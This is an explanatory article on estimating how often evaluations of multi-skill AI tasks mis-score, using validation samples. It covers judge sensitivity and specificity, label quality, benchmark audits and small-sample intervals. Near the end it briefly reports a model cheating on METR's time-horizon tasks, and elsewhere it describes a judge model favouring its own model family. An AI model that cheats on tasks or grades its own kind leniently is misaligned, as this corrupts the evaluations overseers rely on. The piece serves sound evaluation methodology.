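# Estimating how often evaluations of combined AI skills are wrong, using a small validated sample

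## What does it mean for an evaluation of combined skills to be wrong?

An evaluation of an AI model is a collection of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Many evaluations test one ability per task, but evaluations of combined skills use tasks that each require several. For example, an agent that handles a customer's complaint may have to search an inbox, look up an order, read the refund policy and write to a calendar. A *combination* is the specified set of skills or tools that one task requires, and *k* is the number of skills or tools in that set.

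The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Twenty tools give 1,140 sets of three. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,000 skills give more than 10^10 sets of four and more than 10^12 sets of five. Nobody can check more than a small share of these by hand. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests tool use with 220 tools and 1,000 tasks, and each task took experts an average of 4.6 hours to write, verify and document. The tasks need about four tools each, and 220 tools give roughly 95 million sets of four.

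So evaluators take shortcuts. They score outputs with a *judge*, an automated procedure (a program or a language model) that labels each output a success or a failure. For untested combinations, they either use a *predictor*, a model that forecasts a combination's success rate without testing it, or assume that the tested combinations are representative of the rest.

One task from MCP-Atlas shows how a combination of skills leads to a score. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which language models find and call outside tools. The task combines three skills (k = 3): searching an archive of research papers, searching the note-keeping application Notion, and querying a Notion database. The user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of the user's own best-performing campaign from 2015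 to 2023. The model sees twelve tools, nine of them distractors, and the user doesn't name any of the twelve. The output is the model's final answer.

A language model then compares the answer with five claims that experts wrote in advance, one of which is that three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15%. It scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and the answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. The tested model's reported score is the share of tasks it passes.

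Suppose a model finds the paper but reports only one of the three tied campaigns. A careful judge might give full marks for the two claims about the paper and half marks for the three about the campaigns. The average is then 0.70, and the task fails. If the judge wrongly gives full marks to just one of the campaign claims, the average rises to 0.80 and the task counts as a success.

### Judge error, predictor error and selection error

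That slip is a *judge error*, meaning that the judge misreads the output. Such errors can be large, and they go in both directions. *SEQUOR*, a test of instruction following over long conversations, uses a judge that wrongly rejects 11.5% of correct answers, according to *Instruction Capacity* (2026). The same paper cites a comparison on answers to ten instructions at once, all of which a program can check. The program found that 21.3% of the answers fulfilled every instruction, while the judge found that 65.7% did.

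A *predictor error* is a wrong forecast for a combination that nobody tested. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives an example from language models that had learned separate skills for manipulating digits. Accuracy was between 88.2% and 100% when a model applied two skills in successive calls, but between 0.9% and 6.4% when it had to apply both in one call. A predictor that multiplied the success rates of the separate skills would have forecast near-certain success. The tests included models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, so the gap may not carry over to those. Even in the tested models, the same digit skills combined well with operations from their training.

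Multiplying pass rates can also give too low an estimate. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instructions with several constraints, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint and 12.5% of tasks with three. Cubing 33.4% would give an estimate of under 4% for three constraints.

*Selection error* arises when the tested combinations are easier or harder than the ones the score is supposed to describe. In MCP-Atlas, 155 tasks need a web-data service called Oxylabs and only four need a server called context7. The overall pass rate is therefore almost no evidence about combinations that include context7, however good the judge is. The choice of wording can also cause selection error. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, ran seven small open models on eight tasks, using both the original questions and many natural rewordings. The original score was systematically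 off in 38 of the 56 comparisons, by as much as 15 percentage points, and with no consistent direction.

Jo and Wilson connect this to an old equation from educational testing, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. Because the error averages out, a longer test gives a more accurate score. Judge, predictor and selection errors need not average out. If a judge consistently scores too generously, for example, adding more tasks won't correct the bias.

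### Putting numbers on a judge

To count a judge's mistakes, evaluators need to know the right verdicts. A *reference label* is the verdict they treat as true for a case because it comes from a procedure they trust more than the judge. The *validation sample* is the set of cases that have both a reference label and either the judge's verdict or, when a predictor is being tested, the predictor's forecast.

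Two rates then describe the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly successful outputs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly failed outputs that it fails. If 40 of 100 outputs truly succeed, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 36 of the 40 successes and 12 of the 60 failures, so the reported score is 48% when the true score is 40%. If a better model truly succeeds on 80 of 100 outputs, the same judge passes 72 of the successes and 4 of the 20 failures, for a score of 76%. The judge therefore overstates the weaker model's score and understates the stronger model's, even though its error rates haven't changed. A single "accuracy" figure for the judge doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so correcting a score requires both rates.

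The same arithmetic applies to the ten-instruction comparison. Even if that judge passed every correct answer, it must also have passed about 56% of the incorrect ones to reach 65.7%, assuming both figures cover the same answers. Its specificity was therefore at most 44%, lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Both rates are estimated from a sample, so they are uncertain. If a validation sample holds 50 truly successful outputs and the judge passes 45, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% *confidence interval* of about 79% to 96%. If we drew many such samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

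An interval accounts only for the random variation that its calculation models. Bandi and colleagues draw 1,000 tasks at random from their 1,000, with repeats allowed, recompute the pass rate, and do this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives intervals such as 78.2% plus or minus 2.5 points. But the judge's marks stay the same in every draw, so the interval doesn't account for judge error. When they swapped in two other language models as judges, the scores of individual models varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points.

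### Which error rate?

The question "How often is the judge wrong?" is incomplete until someone specifies the *target quantity*, the exact number the evaluation is meant to estimate. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of cases across the 1,140 sets of three tools, with every set counting equally. It could err 5% of the time on each set, or every time on 57 sets and never on the others.

The *average error* is 5% in both worlds. The *error on one combination* is 5% in the even world and either zero or 100% in the lumpy one. The *worst-case error*, the highest on any combination, is 5% in the even world and 100% in the lumpy one. A modest validation sample of randomly chosen cases estimates the average well enough in either world, but it gives little help in telling the two apart, because most combinations contribute no case to it.

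The right measure of error depends on how the evaluation will be used. An average is enough for a leaderboard, but a company that will run one particular set of tools needs the error on that set, and someone who wants to rule out a dangerous combination needs the worst-case error. An average also needs a stated distribution over the sets, because counting every set equally gives a different number from weighting sets by how often people use them. The same three quantities apply to a predictor, whose error is the gap between its forecast and the true success rate.

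### Why judge error changes with k

Suppose a judge grades each skill separately, is right 95% of the time on each, makes its errors independently, and passes an output only if every skill gets a pass. Its sensitivity, the share of fully correct outputs it passes, is 95% for outputs with one skill, 0.95^5 = 77% with five, and 60% with ten, even though its accuracy on each skill stays at 95%.

Under these assumptions, specificity instead rises with k. An output that lacks one of five skills passes only if the judge overlooks the gap and accepts the other four, which happens 0.05 × 0.95^4 = 4% of the time. An output that lacks two passes about 0.2% of the time. So a judge that is as likely to reject a skill that is present as to accept one that is absent increasingly understates models' performance as k grows.

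Many judges are biased toward passing or failing responses, and a larger k magnifies that bias. The gap between the earlier figures of 21.3% and 65.7% is an example. If instructions succeed or fail independently, a true success rate of 86% per instruction gives about 21% on all ten, and a judged rate of 96% gives about 66%. Overstating the success rate on each instruction by ten percentage points therefore triples the score for all ten.

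The 77% figure assumes that the judge's errors on different skills are independent, which may not hold. With 95% accuracy per skill, a fully correct five-skill output could pass anywhere from 75% of the time, if the errors never coincide, to 95%, if they always fall on the same outputs. If errors cluster, the true pass rate would be higher than 77%.

There is little direct evidence here on whether errors cluster across skills, but two findings are indirectly relevant. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) measured how unstable judges' verdicts are on instructions with different numbers of constraints. For most judges, instability across repeated runs was highest at two constraints and declined as constraints were added, perhaps because a longer list makes it clearer what to check. The paper stresses that stability isn't correctness, but a judge's accuracy per skill may well change with k too, whereas 0.95^k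 treats it as constant. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined mistakes that one judge made with high confidence. On one set of dialogue ratings, all five judges in the comparison made every one of those mistakes. This is dependence between judges rather than between skills, and it gives reason to doubt that a second judge will catch what the first one misses.

How often a verdict is wrong also depends on the rule that turns marks into a verdict. MCP-Atlas requires an answer to get 0.75 of the claims right, not all of them. With five claims and a judge that wrongly gives zero to 5% of the claims an answer gets right, this lower threshold raises a fully correct answer's chance of passing from 77% to 98%. But it also lets some incomplete answers pass. If the judge wrongly credits 5% of the claims an answer misses, an answer that misses two of the five passes about 8% of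 the time.

### Skill-Mix and its two judges

Skill-Mix, from 2023, is the original design for testing random combinations of skills. The models it tested and their scores are now out of date, but few later tests show as clearly how changing the judge can affect the results.

Yu and colleagues collected 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference "if P then Q; P; hence Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test item, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, showing all k skills. A text could earn one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length, for a maximum of k + 3.

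In the sewing example, the model wrote that if needles were the keys to melodies, then every stitch would be a note in a symphony, and then asked whether the early bird's song doesn't sound like Mozart. The judge gave no marks for modus ponens, full marks for the red herring and the metaphor, and half a mark for staying on topic. The zero looks right, since the text never asserts that needles are the keys to melodies. The half mark is more questionable, because a red herring has to leave the subject, so using that skill well loses points for staying on topic. Conflicts like this between criteria are another reason to doubt that a judge's errors on them are independent.

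Each model wrote three texts for every combination, and the judge graded each text three times. The majority of the three gradings decided each point. Each combination received the score of its best text, and the model's score was the average over combinations. GPT-4 judged 100 combinations for nearly every model and value of k, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, judged 30.

Voting removes some random errors, but not an error the judge makes all three times. Keeping the best of the three texts suits a question about what a model can do at its best, but it makes false passes more common. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of failed texts, independently, then a combination on which all three texts failed still earns full marks 27% of the time, nearly three times the rate for a single text.

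The percentages below are the shares of combinations on which the two strongest cases for comparison earned full marks.

| Model tested | k | GPT-4 as judge | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 2 | 28% | 90% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 3 | 2% | 47% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 4 | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 36% | 63% |
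| GPT-4 | 6 | 29% | 27% |

One judge scored LLaMA-2-70B-Chat at 28% on combining two skills, and the other scored it at 90%. Chance in the choice of combinations can't explain that gap, because the confidence interval around 28% ends below 38% and the one around 90% begins above 74%. The gap for GPT-4 at k = 5 is less certain, because the intervals, about 27% to 46% and 46% to 78%, just touch. The small number of combinations, thirty, probably also explains the unexpected rise from 57% to 63% when the task got harder.

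A disagreement like this means that at least one judge is wrong on many outputs, but it doesn't show which. Yu and colleagues read samples of the grading themselves and found that GPT-4 was the more accurate judge. They also noticed that LLaMA-2 favoured its own family. At k = 3, it gave full marks to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 33% of combinations and to Mistral-7B on 17%, while GPT-4's rate was zero for both. They saw a smaller bias of this kind among the GPT models. Human grading wasn't an easy solution, because the five graders they recruited disagreed considerably with each other.

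Skill-Mix also shows selection error. Seventeen of its 101 skills turned out to be common in training text. Under a stricter marking rule, which gave no credit for a skill that the model's text mentioned by name, GPT-4 earned full marks on 24% of five-skill combinations. With the same judge and marking rule, it earned full marks on 12% of the combinations that included none of the seventeen common skills. Only about 39% of random five-skill sets avoid all seventeen, so the 12% probably comes from a few dozen combinations and is imprecise.

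A year later, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained small models on texts that GPT-4 wrote and tested them on skills held back from training. GPT-4 was also the main judge, so the models' gains could have come from GPT-4 scoring text in its own style too highly. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company.

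### Evaluations in use in 2026

By 2026 much of the testing had moved from short texts to tools, and a program can judge some of these tests. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) sets tasks that run across several business applications, such as a customer database, an inbox and a calendar, and a program checks whether the right data ended up in the right systems. In April the best models scored below 10%. In September OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 41.4% for that model, its best result at any effort setting.

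The model report *Occamy-1.0* (2026) runs AutomationBench's 600 public tasks alongside the fourth version of BFCL, a function-calling test from Berkeley with 5,106 graded items, and VitaBench, which has 400 tasks on services such as food delivery. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) uses SkillsBench, a set of 88 tasks with a library of 196 skills, judged by fixed programs. *SkillCraft* (2026) gives agents long, repetitive tasks to see whether they build reusable routines from single tools. A program applies the same checks to every output, but people write those checks and can make mistakes. A check that omits a requirement or forbids a valid solution is a judge error.

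Language models still grade answers that no program can check. The closest descendant of Skill-Mix is probably SkillBench, from *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026), which has agent tasks that need two to seven skills and is a different test from SkillsBench. GPT-4.1 both writes the tasks and judges the answers, so the same mistake about a skill can affect both the tasks and the grades. *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, uses five language models to grade every response.

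*ComplexIF* uses both methods, with programs checking the constraints they can verify and a language model judging the rest. It concludes that the language-model scores allow fair comparison between models under one fixed judge, but that an absolute score means little to a reader who doesn't know which judge produced it. Near the top of a table, even the ranking of models can change with the judge. In MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth among the twenty models, depending on which of the three judges scored them.

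## What makes a reference label trustworthy?

Mistakes in the reference labels distort a judge's measured error rate. If an output succeeds but its label is "failure", the judge's correct decision to pass it counts as an error.

### Where the labels come from

Some reference labels come from running a program. Coding benchmarks run tests on the code a model submits, and Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, can check a proof automatically. But the program's check may not match the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains AI benchmarks, uses Lean to check solutions to 68 mathematical problems. A proof that passes does prove the Lean statement, but that statement may differ from the original problem. An AI model wrote 18 of the statements, and Epoch warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

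When an agent has to change something, such as a booking or a patient's record, a program can check the final state of the environment instead of relying on the agent's account. This works only if the program actually inspects that state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compared 34 data-changing tools in four benchmarks with their advertised behaviour and found seven defects. In one clinical benchmark, a tool reports writing each record but is designed to write nothing. The grader accepts the tool's message as evidence, so the score shows whether the agent sent the right request, not whether any record changed. Rerunning the test doesn't help, because the defect is present in every run.

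Evaluators can also build a task around a known answer. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took records of real e-commerce workflows, replaced one correct value with a plausible wrong one, and tested whether agents still completed the task. In one case they changed the category of an article a user had read from "Finance/Stocks" to "Pet/Cat", and the agent then recommended cat litter. They knew the true category because they had made the change. But knowing the true category doesn't show whether a free-form answer solves the user's problem, so they still needed a judge for the final answers.

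Construction seems to work well for simple labels. *ATBench* (2026), a safety test, generated 1,000 records of agents at work, filtered them automatically, and had five of its own researchers read every one. The researchers changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but they concluded that filtering alone wasn't enough for more detailed labels. A designer's known answer can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in τ²-Bench, a test of agents that serve simulated customers, in which the agent took all five expected actions and gave $708 as the figure for two remaining reservations. The agent still failed, because the expected answer was wrong and the checker searched the reply for a fixed piece of text.

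The remaining source is expert review, which evaluators need for questions that no program can check, such as whether a metaphor works. It is usually the most expensive source, and its reliability depends heavily on the review procedure.

### Blind labelling and the RITE study

In *blind double labelling*, at least two people label every case without seeing each other's labels. *Adjudication* then settles the cases where they disagree, through a vote, a discussion or another reviewer. Nobody sees the judge's verdicts until the labels are final, because an unsure labeller might otherwise go along with the judge and make it look more accurate than it is.

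*Switchcraft* (2026) used a quicker procedure without this protection. GPT-5 reviewed 506 tool-calling cases, flagged the labels it considered wrong and suggested replacements. A human reviewer then accepted, declined or edited each suggestion. This can correct many labels, but the reviewer saw GPT-5's answer first, and the procedure misses any wrong label that GPT-5 didn't flag. Testing GPT-5 as a judge against these labels would probably overstate its accuracy.

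Zhang and colleagues used a blind design to test their own judge, the language model GLM-5. They drew 100 rollouts (complete runs of an agent on a task), ten from each of ten models, and recruited six people through a campus forum. Three of the six labelled each rollout. They saw the task, the evidence for the correct answer, the agent's full record and its final answer, and decided whether the answer solved the task. The software locked their labels before it showed them GLM-5's verdict and reasons. The majority of the three blind labels became the reference label. The published percentages imply these counts:

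| | GLM-5: solved | GLM-5: unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority: solved | 67 | 22 | 89 |
| Human majority: unsolved | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The judge and the majority agreed on 76 rollouts, but two graders who passed 89% and 69% of rollouts at random would agree on about 65. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, is only 0.32 here.

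If the human labels are right, GLM-5 has a sensitivity of 67/89, or 75%, and a specificity of 9/11, or 82%. The specificity comes from only eleven failures, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 52% to 95%.

The human labels may not be right, however. GLM-5 was instructed to reject any answer that was incomplete or made an important claim without support. The participants only had to decide whether the answer solved the task, and Zhang and colleagues found that they sometimes accepted answers that were broadly responsive. Each participant also labelled 50 rollouts in a task advertised as taking about 50 minutes, or about a minute per rollout. The humans may therefore have mislabelled some of the 22 answers that only they accepted. An evaluator can avoid much of this ambiguity by writing a definition of success before labelling starts and giving it to both the labellers and the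 judge.

After seeing GLM-5's verdicts and reasons, the participants agreed with its decisions about success 84% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 76%, because it counts individual responses rather than majority votes. It also can't show whether GLM-5's reasons pointed out real omissions or just persuaded people. Zhang and colleagues rightly treat the blind labels as the main test.

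Blinding doesn't remove every shared mistake. GLM-5 and the participants worked from the same reference evidence, so an error in that evidence could mislead both.

Adjudication has a limit too, because it produces a final label even when the question has no clear answer. For *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), reviewers audited 200 tool-calling cases and tried to say why one method had failed in 52 of them. Before adjudication, their agreement on the cause was no better than chance, with a kappa of −0.006. Adjudication still attributed 24 failures to one type and 14 to another. The paper reports this breakdown only as a description. Readers couldn't have known how little it meant if the paper had left out the kappa.

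### How label errors distort a judge's error rate

Suppose every case is a pass or a fail, and a judge and the reference labels are each wrong on 5% of cases. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time if their errors are independent. An evaluator who assumed the labels were correct would estimate the judge's error rate as 9.5%, nearly twice its true value.

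Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If the judge and the labels are wrong on exactly the same cases, they never disagree, and the judge appears perfect. In general, the disagreement rate is the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of cases where both are wrong. A low disagreement rate could therefore mean either that both are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

Label errors matter even more when successes are rare, as they often are for large k. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs truly succeed, the judge is perfect, and 5% of the labels are wrong among both successes and failures. Then 140 outputs will be labeled successes, 95 correctly and 45 wrongly. Of those 140, the judge passes only the 95 real successes, so its measured sensitivity is 68% instead of 100%. Its measured specificity is still above 99%.

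Evaluators often take agreement between experts as a sign that the labels are right. *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings* (Lehner, 2014) sets out the assumptions behind this inference. If raters make independent errors and are all equally accurate on every case, with accuracy p, two of them agree on a pass-or-fail label with probability p² + (1 − p)². All three participants in the RITE study agreed on 80 of the 100 rollouts, so pairs agreed about 87% of the time on average. Under these assumptions, each participant would be about 93% accurate, and a majority of three would be right about 99% of the time.

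On this calculation, nearly all of the 24 disagreements would be GLM-5's mistakes. But if the participants shared a tendency to accept incomplete answers, their errors weren't independent and the 99% figure is far too high. Lehner adds that experts can be less accurate than the system they are checking. He argues that when problems are hard, about the only way to raise agreement is to pick easy cases, which makes the sample unrepresentative.

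### What five human graders could settle

The human graders in Skill-Mix are a good example of weak reference labels. Yu and colleagues asked five PhD students and postdocs in language processing to mark five texts that GPT-4 had written for k = 4. Each text could earn seven points, for a total of 35. For each point, the researchers calculated the spread (standard deviation) of the five human marks and the distance between each machine's mark and the human average. The average spread was 0.261, about the same as the average distance, which was 0.257 for GPT-4 and 0.268 for LLaMA-2.

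Yu and colleagues conclude that humans and machines make errors of similar size when the human average is treated as the truth. This is reasonable, but a difference of 0.004 on five texts is no evidence that GPT-4 grades better than a person. The two machine judges also performed almost equally on this test, even though their grades for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat had differed sharply.

The choice of texts may explain this. GPT-4 wrote all five, and the two judges gave its writing similar scores at k = 4 (52% and 57%). The sample left out the weaker models' texts, on which the judges differed most. The averages also obscure a consistent difference between people and machines. The human graders tended to give lower marks for making sense, while the machines usually awarded that point to more than 90% of texts.

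### Audits of benchmarks in use

Benchmark makers normally treat their programs and answer keys as the truth. Recent audits found many errors in them.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In about two thirds of these cases the checker had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task itself was broken. For example, one benchmark failed an agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books. These figures cover only runs marked as failures, so they don't measure how many runs were wrongly passed, which could offset some of the error.

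OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for errors in both directions. SWE-bench Pro takes coding tasks from the history of real software projects and uses tests to check the model's code. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews then examined these tasks. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

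Some of these tasks have tests that require details missing from the instructions, so correct code fails. Others have tests that barely check the requested feature, so incomplete code passes. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review did so in only 4.1%. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to a model's score, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

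The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, because the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag got no deeper review. If one in ten of those is also broken, the engineers' total rises from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would help estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, when it abandoned the older SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It has now withdrawn that recommendation.

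Even with random sampling, an error estimate can be too low if reviewers miss errors. This may have happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. At launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. In June, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

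The benchmark changed between 2024 and 2026, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors, so the figures aren't fully comparable. The harder Tier 4, added later, doesn't explain the gap, though, because Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems (43%) in the other tiers. The most likely explanation is that the early reviewers missed many errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer who doesn't work through it independently may well accept a wrong answer.

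### Why automatic checks miss systematic errors

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so many teams look for errors automatically. One common method trains a model on the labels and flags cases where the model confidently predicts a different label. This works well when errors are rare and random. If a few letters in a large collection are mislabeled "invoice", the model still learns what letters usually look like, and the method can flag the mislabeled ones.

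It works badly when errors are common and follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern. For example, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in the RVL-CDIP collection and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The original release had never defined its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach first had to write criteria for judging the labels.

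Yet the best reported model agrees with the labels on 98.8% of test pages. If 10.5% of the test labels are also wrong, the model must give the same wrong label on at least 9.3% of pages, because it disagrees with the labels on only 1.2%. Looking for mistakes where the model and the labels disagree would therefore miss at least 88% of them.

Larson and Leach also found ways for a model to match the labels without understanding the documents. About 35% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can learn a wrong label from one copy and repeat it on the other. Identification codes from the lawsuits that produced the documents appear on 92% of pages, and the codes alone predict the label 69% of the time.

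A language model that looks for errors in an answer key could miss the ones it shares with the key. Its flags are useful leads, but only a trusted review of some unflagged cases can show how many errors it missed.

### What a failed run shows

Even a correct label describes only what a system did in one run under certain conditions, not what it is capable of. In an example from Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 had to write three sentences on duelling that used four skills. It wrote four sentences, but fixed the text when asked to check it again. The first attempt would be correctly labelled a failure, even though GPT-4 was able to meet the length limit.

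Limits on time and computing have a similar effect. A model that reaches FrontierMath's limit of a million tokens (the units of text that models process) without submitting an answer scores zero, as it would for a wrong answer. A higher limit might change the label.

The scoring rules also have to cover runs that go wrong for reasons outside the agent's control. Zhang and colleagues excluded 201 of about 4,900 rollouts because a tool in the test environment had broken. A company that wants to know how often its whole system works could reasonably count these as failures, but that would understate the agents' ability.

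Cheating creates the same problem for successes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Better labelling can't close this gap, because reviewers could agree on what the model did in every run and still disagree about how to score it. The right score depends on the target quantity. Someone who wants to know how often the model completes tasks honestly should count a run with cheating as a failure. Someone who wants to know whether the model could have done the task without cheating may learn nothing from that run.

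## Which cases should be validated, and how many?

The simplest way to choose cases is to take a *simple random sample*. The evaluator picks cases at random from all those the judge has scored and gets reference labels for them. Each case has the same chance of selection, so the judge's error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of its error rate on all the scored cases. The estimate doesn't apply to other cases, such as the outputs of a model released later.

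Suppose the judge is wrong on 6 of 200 cases. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4% by Edwin Wilson's 1927 formula. Halving that interval takes about four times as many labels. With 24 errors in 800 cases, the estimate is still 3%, and the interval is 2.0% to 4.4%.

A judge that makes no errors in a validated sample may still make errors on other cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate. Two hundred cases without an error give a limit of 1.5%. Ruling out error rates above 1% takes about 300 error-free cases, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

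Very small samples rule out little. With five cases and no errors, the exact limit is 45%. The same arithmetic applies to a model's own failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 5,694 prompts from a safety test. They collected five responses to each prompt, and 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe response. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 (16%) produced at least one. The overall share of unsafe responses was almost the same in the two runs, 7.50% and 7.54%, so five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average but not to show that an individual prompt would produce no unsafe responses.

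An automated judge decided which responses were unsafe, so some of those 790 may be judge errors. If a judge has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each safe response, it will flag at least one of 150 safe responses 14% of the time.

### Error bars for small samples

The most common interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the *standard error* is the typical size of the random sampling error. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred cases.

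For 6 errors in 200, the common method gives 0.6% to 5.4%, which is lower at both ends than Wilson's interval. With one to three errors, the lower end falls below zero. With no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the judge were certain to make no errors. Bowyer and colleagues show intervals that have zero width or extend outside the possible range on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

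The common formula for a 95% interval estimates the random error from the same few mistakes it uses to estimate the error rate, so a sample with too few mistakes gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. If a judge's true error rate is 3%, the common interval contains that rate in only about 80% of samples of 100 cases, while Wilson's interval contains it in about 97%.

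Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. This is an easier test because most of those accuracies are far from the extremes. Even so, with 100 cases, the common 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. *Bootstrap* intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the original cases, also performed poorly, and if the original cases contain no errors, every resample will contain none either.

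They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. For 6 errors in 200, a Bayesian interval that treats every error rate as equally likely in advance is also about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the choice makes little difference here. Both take a line or two of code in standard software.

### When cases aren't independent

These intervals assume that each case provides independent evidence about the judge. Skill-Mix collects three gradings of each of three texts for every combination, but these nine gradings may not be independent, because a judge that misunderstands one of the skills may make the same mistake in all nine.

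Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if gradings of one combination are no more alike than gradings of different combinations, and 1 if they are always identical. With m gradings per combination, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent gradings by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With nine gradings per combination and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 5, so 900 gradings of 100 combinations provide only as much information as 180 independent gradings. To learn much more, the evaluator needs more combinations, because at this correlation even unlimited gradings of the same 100 would be equivalent to only 200 independent gradings.

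Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this formula on real evaluations. One was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which many are variants of the same template. A small maths model answered 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of its score between samples was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to only about 13 independent ones.

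Ordinary 95% intervals didn't reflect this loss. They were about 13.5 points wide in both designs, but contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

The simple formula also underestimated how much the standard deviation would grow: it predicted a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The samples with 100 templates used a large share of the templates available, and a sample that takes up much of its pool varies less than the formula assumes. Once Qiu accounted for this, the prediction was within 1% of the measured value.

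Dependence isn't always this strong. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 random tasks. An evaluator has to estimate the correlation from a pilot or from earlier results. In Qiu's test, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. For validating a judge, however, the relevant correlation is between the judge's errors, not between the tested model's scores, so a pilot needs reference labels.

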